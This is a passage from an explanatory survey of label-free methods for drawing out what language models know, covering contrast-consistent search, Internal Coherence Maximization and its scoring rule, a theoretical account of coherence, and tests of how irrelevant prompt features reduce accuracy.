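Burns and colleagues give some evidence for this. CCS sometimes worked with only one contrast pair, which suggests that the relevant direction is easy to find. Probes trained on one task, such as film reviews, also often worked on others, such as questions about a passage. In a later essay, Burns argued that a network will have few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a network trained to predict internet text would benefit from representing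 what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each set of beliefs could pass the same consistency tests.

The best results for label-free methods come from Wen and colleagues' Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that predict one another. Its score for a set of labels is

$$\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labelled examples})-(\text{number of contradictions}),$$

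where $P$ is the network's own probability for label $y_i$ on example $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to a maths problem that are both labelled true. The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks one example at a time, gives it the label that the network considers most likely given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

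Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct labels for judging maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions. The method was 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, the same as with correct labels, while people were 60% accurate. Wen and colleagues doubted their results, so they reran the method with the labels removed from the data files, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code.

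They also built a task on which the method should fail. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the network which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing would lead the network to connect quality with the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why such methods work. It treats coherence as a preference for labels to which the pretrained network assigns high probability. It argues that this preference gives the best available worst-case guarantee because a pretrained network is the best practical approximation to the process that generated the data. The guarantee therefore depends on how good that approximation is.

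The argument from prominence concerns particular networks and tasks, whereas an identifiability theorem applies to every crowd that meets its conditions. When the conditions of Kruskal's theorem hold, for example, no second set of parameters could have produced the same votes. Nothing comparable rules out a second set of coherent labels in a network. Labels for political stance can predict one another just as labels for truth can, and which set a search finds depends on which concept is more prominent in the network.

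Canavan and colleagues measured how much prominence matters by adding irrelevant features to maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of the two solutions at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers could measure these losses because they had the correct answers, but they warn that the same failure could go unnoticed on questions that nobody can answer.
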